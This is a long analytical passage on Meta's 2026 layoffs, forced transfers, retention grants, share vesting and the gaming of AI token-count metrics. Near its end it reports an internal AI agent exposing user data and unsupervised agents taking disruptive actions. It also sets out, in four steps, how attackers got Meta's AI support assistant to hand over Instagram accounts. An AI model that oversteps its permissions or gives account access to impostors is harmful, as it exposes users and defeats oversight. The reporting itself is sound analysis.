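Cancelling the second wave could at best settle one of several grievances. Denise Rousseau, in *Psychological and Implied Contracts in Organizations* (1989), developed the idea of the psychological contract, an employee's beliefs about what they and their employer owe each other. These beliefs may be unwritten, and the employer may not share them. After the layoffs of 2022 and 2023, few people at Meta can have believed that the company owed them a secure job. But many engineers did believe that they could choose their team, and the forced transfers broke that understanding before Zuckerberg cancelled the second wave.

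Broken promises are common in ordinary companies. Robinson and Rousseau (1994), in *Violating the Psychological Contract*, surveyed 128 management graduates as they left university and again two years later. About 55% said their employer had broken its obligations to them. These graduates trusted their employers less, were less satisfied and were more likely to have left.

How angry people get about a broken promise depends partly on why they think it was broken. In *When Employees Feel Betrayed* (1997), Morrison and Robinson distinguish reneging, in which an employer knowingly fails to do what it promised, from incongruence, in which the two sides understood the promise differently. In their model, employees who notice a shortfall judge its size and cause, and they are more likely to feel betrayed if they think the employer acted deliberately and treated them unfairly. The model is theoretical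 and the paper has no data of its own, but it fits Meta quite well. Cancelling the cuts makes the shortfall smaller but does little to change employees' views of why it arose.

Evidence on the size of these effects comes mainly from surveys, which report them as correlations. A correlation of 0 means that two things are unrelated, and 1 or −1 means that one predicts the other perfectly.

| Meta-analysis | Compared | Correlation |
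|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues (2007), 51 studies | Broken psychological contract and mistrust | 0.65 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Broken psychological contract and intention to quit | 0.42 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Broken psychological contract and actually leaving | 0.06 |
| Sverke, Hellgren and Näswall (2002), 72 studies | Job insecurity and trust | −0.50 |
| Sverke and colleagues | Job insecurity and intention to quit | 0.28 |

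Zhao and colleagues' *The Impact of Psychological Contract Breach on Work-Related Outcomes* found no statistically significant link between employees' belief that their employer had broken its promises and actual departures. Employees who feel cheated often say they want to leave, but money, visas and the job market affect whether they do. A fall in trust at Meta is therefore weak evidence of how many people left.

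*No Security*, by Sverke and colleagues, is about the fear of losing a job, which can continue even if no layoff follows. Most of the studies in both meta-analyses collected all their data in one questionnaire, so it is hard to separate cause from effect. For example, people who already distrust an employer may be more likely to think it has broken its promises.

In *Trust and Breach of the Psychological Contract*, Robinson (1996) surveyed 125 newly hired managers three times over 30 months. Those who had trusted their employer at the start were less likely to think later that it had broken its promises, and they lost less trust when they did think so. This is some evidence that cancelling the cuts could reassure employees who already trusted Meta but not those who were suspicious of it.

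Fear of being replaced by a machine seems to affect workers in a similar way to other job insecurity. In a New Zealand survey of 120 employees, Brougham and Haar (2018) found that those who expected smart technology to affect their careers were less committed to their employers and more inclined to quit. The sample was small, and the survey came before the current generation of AI. In a more recent Pew Research Center survey of more than 5,000 American workers, 52% were worried about AI's future use at work and 32% expected it to mean fewer job opportunities for them (Lin and Parker, 2025). Many of Meta's employees would therefore probably have worried about AI whatever their management did, though most American workers had no employer with a plan like Project OT.

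### A promise for 2026

In a memo of 12 June, Zuckerberg repeated his assurance that he did not expect more company-wide layoffs "this year". The headline of IANS's *Zuckerberg rules out more Meta layoffs in 2026* (2026) is firmer than his wording. He also offered "as much stability as possible" in Meta's organisation. But he added that he did not want to "overpromise", because Meta could not control how the world was changing, according to The News International's *Mark Zuckerberg addresses more Meta layoff concerns after admitting ‘mistakes’* (2026). He wrote that Meta had made mistakes and "will almost certainly make more".

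The memo was probably honest, and an honest forecast is better than a guarantee that Zuckerberg might have to break. But it left him free to do almost anything from January 2027. He described the smaller teams as something of an experiment, writing that the new roles had allowed Meta to shrink teams because it could "transfer some people back" if it had cut too far. This could reassure employees, since a transfer is easier to reverse than a dismissal, but they could also conclude that Meta would keep adjusting their teams until it found the smallest size that worked.

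Restoring trust by cancelling the cuts runs into what economists call a commitment problem. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that people may not believe a government will follow a policy, even when it sincerely intends to, because they foresee that it will later have reason to change course. Zuckerberg may have meant what he said in June, but employees still had to consider what he would want to do once AI agents could perform more of the work.

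At a company meeting in early July, he gave them a rough date for that. He admitted that agents had developed more slowly than he had expected but predicted improvement within three to six months, or between early October 2026 and early January 2027. That period ends at almost the same time as the year his promise covers.

If management cancelled the second wave because agents were too weak, better agents would bring the threat back even if management's wishes stayed the same. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that agents have a 25% chance of becoming good enough for deep cuts during the next year. Combined with the 56% from the earlier example, that makes the chance of such cuts 14%. If a new model raises the 25% to 75%, the chance of cuts rises to 42%, although the employee's opinion of management hasn't changed. Orosz makes the same point when he compares such a workplace to the "Hunger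 Games", where people have job security "only until the next model release".

In June the agents still needed to improve. According to the post by Bosworth that Politis cites, code changes to Meta's internal platforms had risen 220% in a year, while changes that reached users had risen only 36%. The faster AI progresses, the less that gap can reassure employees. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) estimated the length of software tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that the best models can complete half the time. It found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster in 2024. Even at the seven-month rate, it would grow by about a third in three months and by about 80% in six. Those tasks were mostly self-contained, and changing a product that billions of people use is harder.

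Zuckerberg could have made his promise more credible by making it harder to break. For example, Meta could have guaranteed generous severance terms for several years or signed a job security agreement with staff representatives. Either would have limited his freedom to respond to changes in AI, and the June memo suggests he wanted to keep it.

Meta's finances in the autumn gave Zuckerberg more reason to cut staff costs. Meta (2026) reported that third-quarter revenue grew 26% from a year earlier while costs grew 68%, and that its operating margin fell from 40% to 20%. Much of the increase in costs may have had nothing to do with salaries, but costs rising this fast will make savings on staff more attractive. In the same announcement, Zuckerberg said Meta had launched its "first frontier model" and was seeing "velocity across the board".

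The wording of the promise also left room for cuts before the end of the year. In early November, Meta's French subsidiary was completing an agreement for about 100 of its 300 employees to leave, according to La Lettre's *Meta France lance un plan de départs* (2026). *Meta supprime un tiers de ses effectifs en France* (Ficca, 2026) explains that the departures are voluntary and that 100 is the maximum. The plan therefore breaks no promise about company-wide layoffs. La Lettre links it to the 10% cut Meta announced in April, and it may be a late part of that cut rather than a new round. Even so, Meta was prepared to lose a third of its French staff less than six months after Zuckerberg had offered employees as much stability as possible.

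## Who left, who stayed and what Meta paid to keep them

In the summer after Meta's May 2026 layoffs, a number of senior engineers gave notice, and the company began offering them shares worth $400,000 to more than $1 million to stay. The total number of resignations is unclear because the evidence is limited to a few interviews and headcount figures that also reflect layoffs and hiring.

### Why layoffs lead to resignations

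People usually stay in a job as long as it seems better than what they could get elsewhere. A layoff makes the job worse for those who keep it. Their pay is less certain, they have fewer colleagues to share the work, and they may think less of the people in charge. It also gives them a reason to find out what other companies would pay, which many people in comfortable jobs never do.

Orosz writes that the AI infrastructure engineer who expected a 50% chance of dismissal started looking for another job a few weeks before 20 May. The engineer kept the job at Meta, but the search produced offers from Google and several startups. British staff whose notices Meta withdrew had also started looking by then.

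Employees with the best outside offers tend to leave first, even if everyone is equally unhappy. Suppose three engineers each earn $500,000 a year and could earn $480,000, $400,000 and $300,000 elsewhere. If the layoffs make working at Meta feel as bad as a $50,000 pay cut, only the first engineer has a reason to go. The second would leave only if it felt like a cut of more than $100,000, and the third only if it felt like a cut of more than $200,000.

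Some evidence for this comes from factories. According to an abstract that a reader posted under the blog article *The Hidden Costs of Layoffs* (2008), workers who left closing plants up to two quarters early had earned more, on average, than those who stayed until they lost their jobs. But a closing plant gives everyone a reason to leave, and earnings are only a rough measure of ability. The best-paid engineers at Meta also had the most to lose by resigning, because they would forfeit shares that Meta had granted but not yet paid out.

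### Research on resignations after downsizing

*Keeping your headcount when all about you are losing theirs* (Trevor and Nyberg, 2008) used data on about 200 companies in several industries to study whether companies that cut jobs later lose more people voluntarily. Companies that had laid off 0.5% of their staff averaged 13% turnover, according to a press release quoted in *The Hidden Costs of Layoffs*. That was 2.6 percentage points higher than at companies with no layoffs, so the extra resignations outnumbered the layoffs by about five to one.

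People more often quote another version of the result, in which laying off 1% of a workforce leads to a 31% increase in voluntary turnover the next year. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Layoffs That Don’t Break Your Company* gives this version, for example. The increase is relative, so it would raise turnover from the 10.4% implied for companies without layoffs to about 13.6%.

The two versions are compatible, and together they suggest that turnover rises steeply with the first few dismissals and more slowly after that. Dismissing the first 0.5% of staff adds 2.6 points to turnover, while dismissing the next 0.5% adds only about 0.6. Multiplying the 31% by ten would therefore be wrong for Meta, which dismissed about 10% of its staff.

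If 10.4% of the roughly 67,500 people who remained at Meta would have resigned in an ordinary year, that would be about 7,000 resignations. A 31% increase would add about 2,200, and a cut as deep as Meta's would presumably add more. These estimates are rough, because Meta's normal rate may be quite different and a comparison of companies from before 2008 is weak evidence about engineers during an AI boom.

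Companies that lay people off are often in trouble, so their employees might have left anyway. Trevor and Nyberg tested their causal explanation by looking at employees' commitment to the organisation, and found that lower commitment helped explain the link between layoffs and resignations. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because a failing business could also reduce commitment. Meta's revenue was at a record, however, so its employees were not leaving a failing business.

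The effect was weaker at companies with practices that tie employees to the organisation or assure them of fair procedures. The blog post *Who can downsize without detriment?* (2009) lists paid sabbaticals, on-site childcare, defined benefit pensions and flexible hours among the practices that helped. The effect was also weaker at companies with an ombuds office, where employees can take complaints confidentially, according to *Study Shows Ombuds Mitigate Hidden Costs of Downsizing* (2009).

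Layoffs led to a larger rise in resignations at companies that helped employees develop their careers. A likely reason is that well-trained employees are attractive to other employers. Meta had hired very capable engineers and let them gain experience by moving between teams, so resignations there would probably be relatively high.

Spreitzer and Mishra (2002) argue in *To stay or go* that layoff survivors feel less threatened, and so more attached to their employer, if they think the layoffs were fair and top management is trustworthy. They expect the same of employees who feel empowered in their work. Meta was weak on fairness, trust and empowerment by June, when it had just moved thousands of people without asking them.

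Meta had one strong hold on its employees, their unvested shares. Like a defined benefit pension, these make leaving expensive. But they give people a strong reason to stay only while they are worth a lot, and many engineers' most valuable shares were about to finish vesting.

### How many people left

Meta had 78,450 employees at the end of September 2025 (Meta, 2025) and 78,865 at the end of December (Meta, 2026, annual results). By 30 June 2026 the number had fallen to 75,472 (Meta, 2026, second-quarter results), but that still included about 8,000 people whom Meta had dismissed in May.

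Since those 8,000 were still in the count, their dismissal cannot explain any of the fall of about 3,400 between December and June. The fall is the number of people who left in other ways, such as resignation or dismissal for poor performance, minus the number Meta hired. Very different combinations give the same result:

| Assumed annual rate of other departures | Departures, January to June | Hires needed to match the filings |
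|---|---|---|
| 10.4% | 4,100 | 700 |
| 13.6% | 5,400 | 2,000 |
| 20% | 7,900 | 4,500 |

The first row would mean an ordinary half-year with hardly any hiring, and the last would mean a serious wave of resignations partly hidden by recruitment. Meta's quarterly results don't include an attrition rate that would show which row is closer to the truth. Hiring probably slowed from late April, when Meta told staff it would leave 6,000 open roles unfilled (Bloomberg, *Meta Tells Staff It Will Cut 10% of Jobs*, 2026). But the company had also planned to recruit for AI and other priority areas in 2026.

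Headcount for the end of September is even harder to interpret, because Meta expected only "the majority" of the dismissed employees to have dropped out of the count by then. Even if hiring exactly matched resignations over the summer, headcount could be anywhere from about 67,500, if all of them had dropped out, to about 71,400, if just over half had. Several thousand resignations could therefore go unnoticed.

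Headcount also gives every employee the same weight. If 200 principal engineers resigned, the total would fall by less than 0.3%, but some teams might lose the only person who understood a critical system. The interviews cover few people but are more informative about such losses.

### Where the engineers went

The two main destinations were Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Orosz. Both could match Meta's pay. Neither was listed in August, but both organised sales where employees could cash in some of their shares, and Orosz expected them to go public within three to twelve months. Google and smaller AI startups also hired from Meta.

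These companies would have tried to hire Meta's engineers even if Meta had laid off nobody. Some of the departures therefore say more about the demand for people who can build AI systems than about conditions at Meta. The individual cases are helpful here, because in several of them the engineer started looking for a reason unconnected with pay:

| Engineer | Outside option | What Meta offered | Result |
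|---|---|---|---|
| Senior engineer forced into data labelling | Google, at first for less than Meta paid | Large retention grant | Left after Google raised its offer |
| Two engineers | Anthropic | Grants of over $1 million | Both refused and left |
| Another engineer | Anthropic | Grant of over $1 million | Accepted, then left a month later |
| AI infrastructure engineer | Google and AI startups | A supportive new manager | Stayed a month, then resigned to join a startup |
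| Engineer planning to start a company | Self-employment | Hints of a large share grant around January | Agreed to stay until the end of the year |

The first engineer is the clearest case of someone leaving because of the work. They had decided to go to Google even though it would pay less.

The infrastructure engineer's reasons were more mixed. In notes that Orosz quotes, the engineer listed good reasons to stay, including high pay, fairly relaxed on-call duty and systems of a size that few other companies have. The engineer's complaints were terrible morale, constant reorganisations and little confidence in directors and vice-presidents. The engineer also feared a "doom loop", in which well-paid but unmotivated people slow down the whole company.

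Having a new manager outweighed all this for a month. Then the founder of one of the startups spent more time with the engineer, convinced them that they would matter there as a person, and offered significantly more shares. Orosz traces the resignation to the layoffs, and the engineer did only start looking because of them, but the founder's better offer must have contributed too.

### The retention grants

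Until 2026, Meta generally did not try to keep employees who resigned. Long-serving engineers told Orosz that the company made no counteroffers and did not negotiate. But by August it seemed to be offering one-off retention grants to most of the staff engineers who had resigned in the previous few weeks. The seven staff and principal engineers Orosz interviewed knew of nobody in the two grades below who had received one.

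The grants ranged from $400,000 to more than $1 million and vested, or paid out in instalments, over three years. The amount depended heavily on which other company had made the engineer an offer. All of Meta's offers above $1 million went to people with offers from Anthropic or OpenAI, while two engineers with offers from smaller AI startups got $400,000 and $600,000. Orosz gives the vesting period as four years for the three engineers with Anthropic offers, so the terms may have varied. A $1 million grant pays about $333,000 a year over three years and $250,000 a year over four.

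Meta was paying far more per person to keep these people than it had just paid to dismiss others. It recorded $1.18 billion in severance costs for the May layoffs, or about $148,000 for each of the 8,000 people. The smallest grant that Orosz confirmed is almost three times as much. The comparison is a little unfair because the 8,000 included many people in lower-paid jobs. Still, Meta might have needed fewer grants if it had not unsettled its engineers.

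None of the engineers known to have had both a retention grant and an offer from Google or Anthropic stayed at Meta for long. Orosz does not report what each of his seven interviewees eventually did, so the grants may have kept some of the others.

In the Google case, Meta's grant backfired and only raised its competitor's offer. The engineer was going to accept a low offer from Google when Meta offered the grant. The engineer showed Google the amount as proof of how much Meta valued them. Google then raised its offer above Meta's, and the engineer accepted it.

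A grant that vests over years also does little to hold someone in the first few months, because an engineer can accept it and keep looking for another job. The engineer who accepted and then left for Anthropic a month later forfeited the shares, but was otherwise no worse off for having accepted them.

### Rewarding the threat to leave

After Meta changed its policy and began offering shares to engineers who resigned, even those who were happy to stay could gain by giving notice. Two of the engineers told Orosz that they had not needed to show an offer letter. Their director and human resources offered them shares after they said they were resigning.

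Whether such a bluff is worth trying depends on the chance that Meta responds with a grant. Suppose an engineer hopes for $400,000 over three years, or about $133,000 a year, and that if Meta lets them go, their next job will be worth $50,000 a year less to them. The bluff leaves the engineer better off on average if the chance of a grant is above about 27%, because 0.27 × $133,000 is about the same as 0.73 × $50,000. If most staff engineers who resigned did get an offer, the chance was well above that. An engineer with an equally good job waiting elsewhere would lose nothing if Meta let them go.

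Other employees could not use this method. An engineer on a work visa whose bluff fails may have to find a new sponsor quickly or leave the country. Mid-level and senior engineers apparently got no such offers. Someone who likes their team and has never looked elsewhere may not think of resigning, or may think it dishonest to bluff.

This could embitter people. Of two staff engineers who do the same work equally well, one might resign and receive $600,000 while the other gets nothing for staying through the layoffs. The second may conclude that Meta pays for disloyalty. Orosz describes no such case, so this resentment is a prediction, but his article made it more likely because any engineer at Meta could now read what some colleagues had been able to get.

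Meta still had a reason to offer grants only to employees who resigned. If 50 of 1,000 staff engineers resign, giving each of the 50 a $400,000 grant costs $20 million. Giving one to all 1,000 costs $400 million, most of which would go to people who were not planning to leave. The cheaper policy works best if few employees know about it, which is hard to ensure at a company whose staff leak so much.

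Meta could compromise by offering grants to its most important engineers before they resign. This would not reward threats to leave, but managers would have to know who was essential. Managers who did know had little say in the spring, when, according to Orosz, Meta transferred some teams' most experienced engineers without consulting their managers.

### The pay cliff

Many engineers were also about to lose a large part of their pay for a reason unrelated to the layoffs. Meta sets the number of shares when it makes a grant, so the employee gains if the share price rises later. According to Orosz, the share price was about $200 in March 2022 and March 2023, $500 in March 2024 and $580 in March 2025. In August 2026 it was $540.

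Take an engineer who received a $400,000 grant at $200 a share, vesting over four years:

1. The grant consists of 2,000 shares, so it pays 500 shares a year.
2. At $540, those 500 shares are worth $270,000.
3. When the grant runs out, Meta replaces it with another $400,000 grant, now at $540 a share. This consists of about 741 shares, or 185 a year.
4. At $540, those 185 shares are worth about $100,000.

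The engineer's pay falls by $170,000 a year, even though Meta has been as generous as before. To prevent this, Meta would need to make a new grant of $1.08 million.

In practice most employees have several grants at once, because Meta adds a smaller one, called an equity refresher, each year. This spreads the fall over a longer period. Suppose that an engineer gets a $100,000 refresher every March, that each one vests evenly over four years, and that the price stays at $540 from August 2026. Valuing all the shares at $540 gives the following annual income from shares:

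| Year | Grants paying out | Income from shares |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 to March 2026 | 2022, 2023, 2024, 2025 | $185,000 |
| March 2026 to March 2027 | 2023, 2024, 2025, 2026 | $143,000 |
| March 2027 to March 2028 | 2024, 2025, 2026, 2027 | $100,000 |

On these assumptions, the first fall came in March 2026, the same month as the leaked layoff plans, and the second is due in March 2027. Orosz expects pay to drop by the end of 2026 for employees with the old grants, and the exact date depends on when each person's shares vest.

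The cliff could cause resignations even if morale were excellent. Suppose a rival offers the engineer in the first example the same salary and $150,000 a year in shares. While the old grant is paying $270,000, moving would cost the engineer $120,000 a year. After the grant runs out, moving would bring in an extra $50,000, even though neither Meta nor the rival has changed its policy.

Low morale and the pay cliff can also reinforce each other. An engineer who dislikes the job may put up with it for $270,000 a year in shares and resign when that falls to $100,000. Both pay and morale would then have contributed to the resignation, since the engineer might have stayed if either had been better. Ryan Nystrom, who builds AI at the software company Notion, told friends at Meta that "the handcuffs are an illusion", in a post that Orosz quotes. But a large grant from 2023 did give its holder a financial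 reason to stay, though that reason was weakening.

Some of the retention grants would roughly fill the gap. A $600,000 grant over three years pays $200,000 a year, slightly more than the $170,000 that the engineer in the example loses. A $400,000 grant pays only about $133,000 a year and would leave that engineer worse off. A large retention grant may therefore mostly replace pay the engineer is losing rather than add to it.

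Meta could find out how much the cliff matters by comparing resignations among people with different grants. If pay is the main cause, engineers who joined in 2024 or later should leave much less often than those with large grants from 2022 and 2023. If the main cause is how Meta treated its engineers, resignations should be concentrated in the teams that lost the most people and among engineers forced to transfer. The cases Orosz describes point more to the second explanation, but he found them by talking to people who were unhappy with Meta.

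### Waiting for the refreshers

Some engineers were staying at least until the end of the year to see what refreshers they would get. Managers persuaded the engineer who wanted to start a company to wait by hinting at large refreshers around January, which for that engineer could exceed $1 million. Everyone Orosz discussed the cliff with expected more people to leave, but some thought unusually large refreshers could prevent it.

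Meta reported that its share-based compensation had already risen 58% in a year, to $7.66 billion in the second quarter of 2026, although it had 1% fewer employees. Retention grants can't explain much of the increase. Even 1,000 grants of $1 million each, spread over three years, would add only about $83 million a quarter, or 3% of the increase, and Meta seems to have made most of its offers after the quarter ended. A better explanation is the cost of recruiting AI specialists, since Meta had told investors in January to expect higher pay costs because of "investments in technical talent".

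In October Meta announced that it would create a new class of non-voting shares in January 2027, partly to pay employees, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Meta will then be able to issue more shares without diluting the voting power of existing shareholders, including Zuckerberg. Paying employees in shares also saves cash, which is useful to Meta because its free cash flow was negative $2.12 billion in the third quarter. The announcement does not show that the refreshers will be larger than usual, though its timing will probably encourage employees to hope so.

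The wait also makes it hard to judge Meta's retention from the second half of 2026. An engineer who has decided to leave but wants to see the January refresher first still counts as an employee in December. If many people are waiting, resignations could rise in early 2027 even if morale has improved by then.

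## What employees were rewarded for

Meta offered large share grants to some engineers it particularly wanted to keep. For most employees, though, pay and job security depended mainly on its performance review, the Performance Summary Cycle (PSC). Managers receive quotas for how many people they may put in each rating band. If the quota for the lowest band were 10%, five people in a group of 50 would be put there even if all 50 had done good work.

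Orosz considers this process very strict compared with Google's and Apple's. Managers argue over the ratings, and some criticize engineers on other teams so that their own engineers rank higher. They can use metrics to argue against engineers they have never worked with, for example by pointing out that one reviewed less code than someone else. These metrics have included business impact, the number of code reviews and, before AI, the number of lines written. Orosz says that after a few years, engineers learn that the best protection is to beat their peers on every metric.

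The move to pods probably made numbers more important. A unit head with 30 to 50 people could hardly know each person's work well, and pod leads would direct the daily work without a manager's formal authority. TechSpot quotes an internal post in which one employee assigned to run a pod complained of having no access to "ratings & manager tools".

### Token counts and the fear of dismissal

Meta had been encouraging staff to use AI since at least 2025, when it tried to turn AI adoption into a game. In early 2026 it made AI tools compulsory for engineers. It also added token use and AI-assisted coding to the hundreds of metrics in its performance system, Long Yue writes in *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*, a Chinese report on Meta's later policy change. Gale, the chief people officer, had told employees that "AI-driven impact" would be a focus of their 2026 reviews.

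When Meta confirmed the layoffs in April, engineers also learned that managers would look at their AI token counts. Some feared that a low count would mark them as underperformers. Orosz writes that engineers responded by using AI tools just to generate tokens, a habit known as "tokenmaxxing".

The coming layoffs made a high token count more valuable to employees. Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing the job would cost an engineer $200,000. If the engineer thinks a high count lowers the chance of dismissal from 12% to 8%, it is worth $8,000 to them. In a quieter year, when it might lower the chance from 2% to 1%, it would be worth only $2,000. Meta pays for the tokens, so the engineer has little reason to economise. This incentive exists as long as the engineer believes the count matters, even if no manager uses it.

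Ranking employees against each other makes the waste worse. If everyone doubles their token use, nobody's rank changes, but Meta's bill doubles. An engineer who thinks the exercise is silly still falls behind by refusing to take part.

Bosworth, the chief technology officer, gave employees conflicting messages about AI use. In an April memo he wrote that nobody should use AI tools just for the sake of it and that token use was no measure of impact. But earlier in the year he had praised an engineer who spent as much on tokens as they earned and produced five to ten times as much work, according to Huxiu's *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026), and he wanted no limit on such spending. Engineers afraid of dismissal could easily have concluded that using too many tokens was safer than using too few.

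Whether anyone was dismissed because of a low count is in dispute. According to Huxiu, the 26 employees suing Meta allege that it considered token use and AI activity when choosing whom to dismiss, and that it did not pause the count during medical or other leave. By that method, someone on leave for three of the six months under review would appear to have used AI about half as much as an equally active colleague.

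Meta dropped the metric at the start of September. Two executives, Maher Saba and Santosh Janardhan, told engineers that the company "will not use AI adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate impact" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung*). Managers should instead consider the quality of the work, its speed and the difficulty of the problems. By then, AI agents were helping with 93% of code changes, so Meta had little left to gain from rewarding their use.

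A Meta spokesperson told Wired that the company had always judged people by their contributions and had never used labels such as "AI Native" in reviews. But Wired reported that the new guidelines removed "usage of AI" as a criterion, which suggests that it had been one.

### The leaderboard and the 60.2 trillion tokens

The best-known evidence of tokenmaxxing is a leaderboard that an employee built independently on Meta's internal network. Called "Claudeonomics" after Anthropic's Claude models, it ranked the 250 heaviest users among more than 85,000 employees and gave the leaders titles such as "Token Legend". Neither Zuckerberg nor Bosworth made the list. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) also gives the figure of 85,000. This is higher than Meta's official headcount of about 79,000, so the leaderboard may have included contractors.

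Employees used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, The Information reported on 6 April. The leaderboard closed two days later, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries. Later that month, Reuters reported that Meta would dismiss 10% of its staff. Employees used these tokens before Meta confirmed any cuts, although Orosz presents the leaderboard and the fear of layoffs together. Reuters' March report of possible layoffs could have encouraged this use, as could competition for a silly title, and some of it was surely ordinary work.

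Orosz estimates that the tokens would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, or about $15 per million tokens. Huxiu uses $5 per million tokens for the same period, which gives a third of that total. Orosz expects Meta had a discount and might have paid $100 million or more.

| Price per million tokens | Cost for 30 days | Cost per employee |
|---|---|---|
| $15, implied by Orosz's $900 million | $903 million | $10,600 |
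| $5, Huxiu's price for Claude Opus 4.6 | $301 million | $3,500 |
| $1.66, implied by a bill of $100 million | $100 million | $1,200 |

The $900 million figure is probably too high even at list prices, because AI companies usually charge several times more for text a model writes than for text it reads, and agents mostly read. Average use was about 708 million tokens per employee, or 24 million a day, which is far more than anyone could read. But an agent may reread the same long files at every step, so even ordinary work can produce large counts.

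The top user consumed about 281 billion tokens, roughly 400 times the average. That averaged 108,000 tokens a second, day and night, which only a large number of agents running at once could do. Some employees left agents running for hours to raise their totals, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*. Orosz believes such waste made up a large part of the 60.2 trillion tokens, but no published figure separates it from useful work.

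### Why measured work displaces careful review

Wasted tokens cost Meta money, but the metric could do more harm by leading engineers to neglect other work. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Most jobs consist of several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Employees have limited time and energy, so a stronger reward for the measured task draws effort away from the rest.

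Take an engineer who divides a 40-hour week between producing code and carefully reviewing it. The numbers are invented, and the points stand for how much the engineer wants to spend an hour in a certain way:

1. The engineer takes pride in catching mistakes. The first hour of review is worth 20 points, and each further hour is worth one point less. An hour of producing code is always worth 8 points. The engineer therefore reviews for 12 hours, until another hour would be worth no more than producing code, and spends the other 28 hours producing it.
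2. The company starts to reward output, which adds 6 points to each hour of producing code. The engineer now stops reviewing after 6 hours and produces code for 34.
3. An hour of producing code is worth $100 to the company and an hour of review is worth $200. The company gains $600 a week in code and loses $1,200 in review.

The engineer spends 21% more time on the task the company measures, and the company is $600 a week worse off. If fear of dismissal raised the extra reward from 6 points to 12, the engineer would stop reviewing.

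Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who cannot measure an important task may do better to weaken the reward for other tasks, or even to pay a fixed salary. That works only if people do some of the unmeasured task by choice, as the engineer does at first. Low morale can therefore do the same damage as a bad metric. If the engineer cared less about the product, so that the first hour of review was worth 14 points instead of 20, review would fall to 6 hours even with no reward for output.

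Meta counted code reviews, but a hurried approval added as much to the count as a careful one. Orosz reports that by June, most people on the core infrastructure and security teams were releasing AI-generated code that only another AI had reviewed. He thought an engineer who caused an outage by reviewing code badly would probably keep their job, while one who wrote code by hand might lose it.

In September Meta stopped rewarding token use, which is roughly what Holmström and Milgrom would recommend. But managers now have to judge quality themselves, which is difficult for someone with 50 people to assess. Reports of the new guidelines mention no change to the rating quotas.

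### Code, features and incidents

Meta's internal data gives some idea of what the extra code achieved. According to *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features* (Cornelißen, 2026), Bosworth's June post reported a 220% rise in code changes to internal platforms and a 36% rise in changes that reached users as new or upgraded features. Major incidents rose 40% and the time spent resolving them rose 70%, but these figures come from other internal posts and may cover a different period. Meta declined to comment on the data.

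The percentages are easier to compare using invented totals for the previous year of 1,000 code changes, 100 user-facing changes, 10 incidents and 100 hours spent resolving them. The choice of totals does not affect the ratios.

| | Year before | 2026 | Per code change | Per user-facing change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 1,000 | 3,200 | | +135% |
| User-facing changes | 100 | 136 | −57% | |
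| Incidents | 10 | 14 | −56% | +3% |
| Hours resolving incidents | 100 | 170 | −47% | +25% |

User-facing changes per code change fell by about 57%, but the code that produced no user-facing change was not necessarily useless. Much infrastructure work never reaches users as a feature, and some takes months to do so. Teams may also have been trying out more ideas. Ime Archibong, a product executive who ran an early pilot of pods, compared AI tools to a fast break in basketball that "lets you take more shots". With that approach, teams would normally make more attempts per finished feature.

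Incidents per code change also fell by more than half, which could reflect better AI-written code or just smaller changes. If engineers split every change into three, incidents per change fall by two-thirds and the product is no safer. User-facing changes are a better basis for comparison because they are harder to inflate, and incidents per user-facing change were roughly level. Each incident took about 21% longer to resolve than the year before.

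AI agents caused at least some of the trouble. Infrastructure teams warned about reliability in March, before most of the transfers and the layoffs. *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) recounts a report by The Information that, also in March, an AI agent built by Meta exposed sensitive user data to people without permission to see it. An internal post in April warned that unsupervised agents were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute".

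Understaffing may explain little of the extra time per incident. Headcount in some engineering units had fallen by as much as 30% by the end of May, and teams that had lost their experts would need longer to find a fault. But most of those departures came in late April and May, so they had little time to affect the incident data if it covers a whole year, or even the first five months of 2026.

Producing more code without a matching gain elsewhere seems common, even at companies that did not go through Meta's upheaval. According to LeadDev's *Meta tried to shrink engineering teams around AI* (2026), DX, which sells software for measuring engineering work, studied more than 500 organisations and found that the median number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, rose 37% over four quarters. The share of time engineers spent on new capabilities stayed about the same, and DX's index of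 how easily developers can do their work fell from 67 to 65. Meta's 220% is much larger than DX's 37%, and the gap could reflect heavier use of agents, pressure to raise personal numbers, or a different way of counting.

Meta stopped using token counts in reviews in September, so it could find out how much of the increase was gaming. If code changes then fell while user-facing changes held steady, many of the earlier code changes were probably made to look productive. Meta could measure the effect of understaffing by comparing incidents on teams that lost many engineers with incidents on teams that lost few.

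The 36% rise in user-facing changes is also substantial, even though it is much smaller than the 220% figure. Meta had 1% fewer employees than a year earlier, so user-facing changes per employee rose by more than a third. But if a team loses 60% of its people, each remaining person has to produce 2.5 times as much to maintain the team's output. A 36% gain per person would make up for a cut of only about 26%, even assuming that the gain came from AI, would continue after the cut, and applied to every kind of work.

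### The Instagram takeover

The most public failure of the period let hackers take over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant for access. Meta had announced in March that the assistant would be able to reset passwords. The attack took four steps:

1. The attacker used software that made their connection appear to come from near the account owner's home.
2. They asked the assistant to link the account to an email address that they controlled.
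3. Meta's system sent a code to that address, and then a password reset link, without checking that the address belonged to the owner.
4. The attacker chose a new password and logged in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity.

The hijacked accounts included the dormant Obama White House account and those of the cosmetics retailer Sephora and a senior Space Force official, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. Meta reported that 20,225 people were affected. The true number may be lower, because some owners may have reset their own passwords through the same tool. In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta called its count for that state an upper bound.

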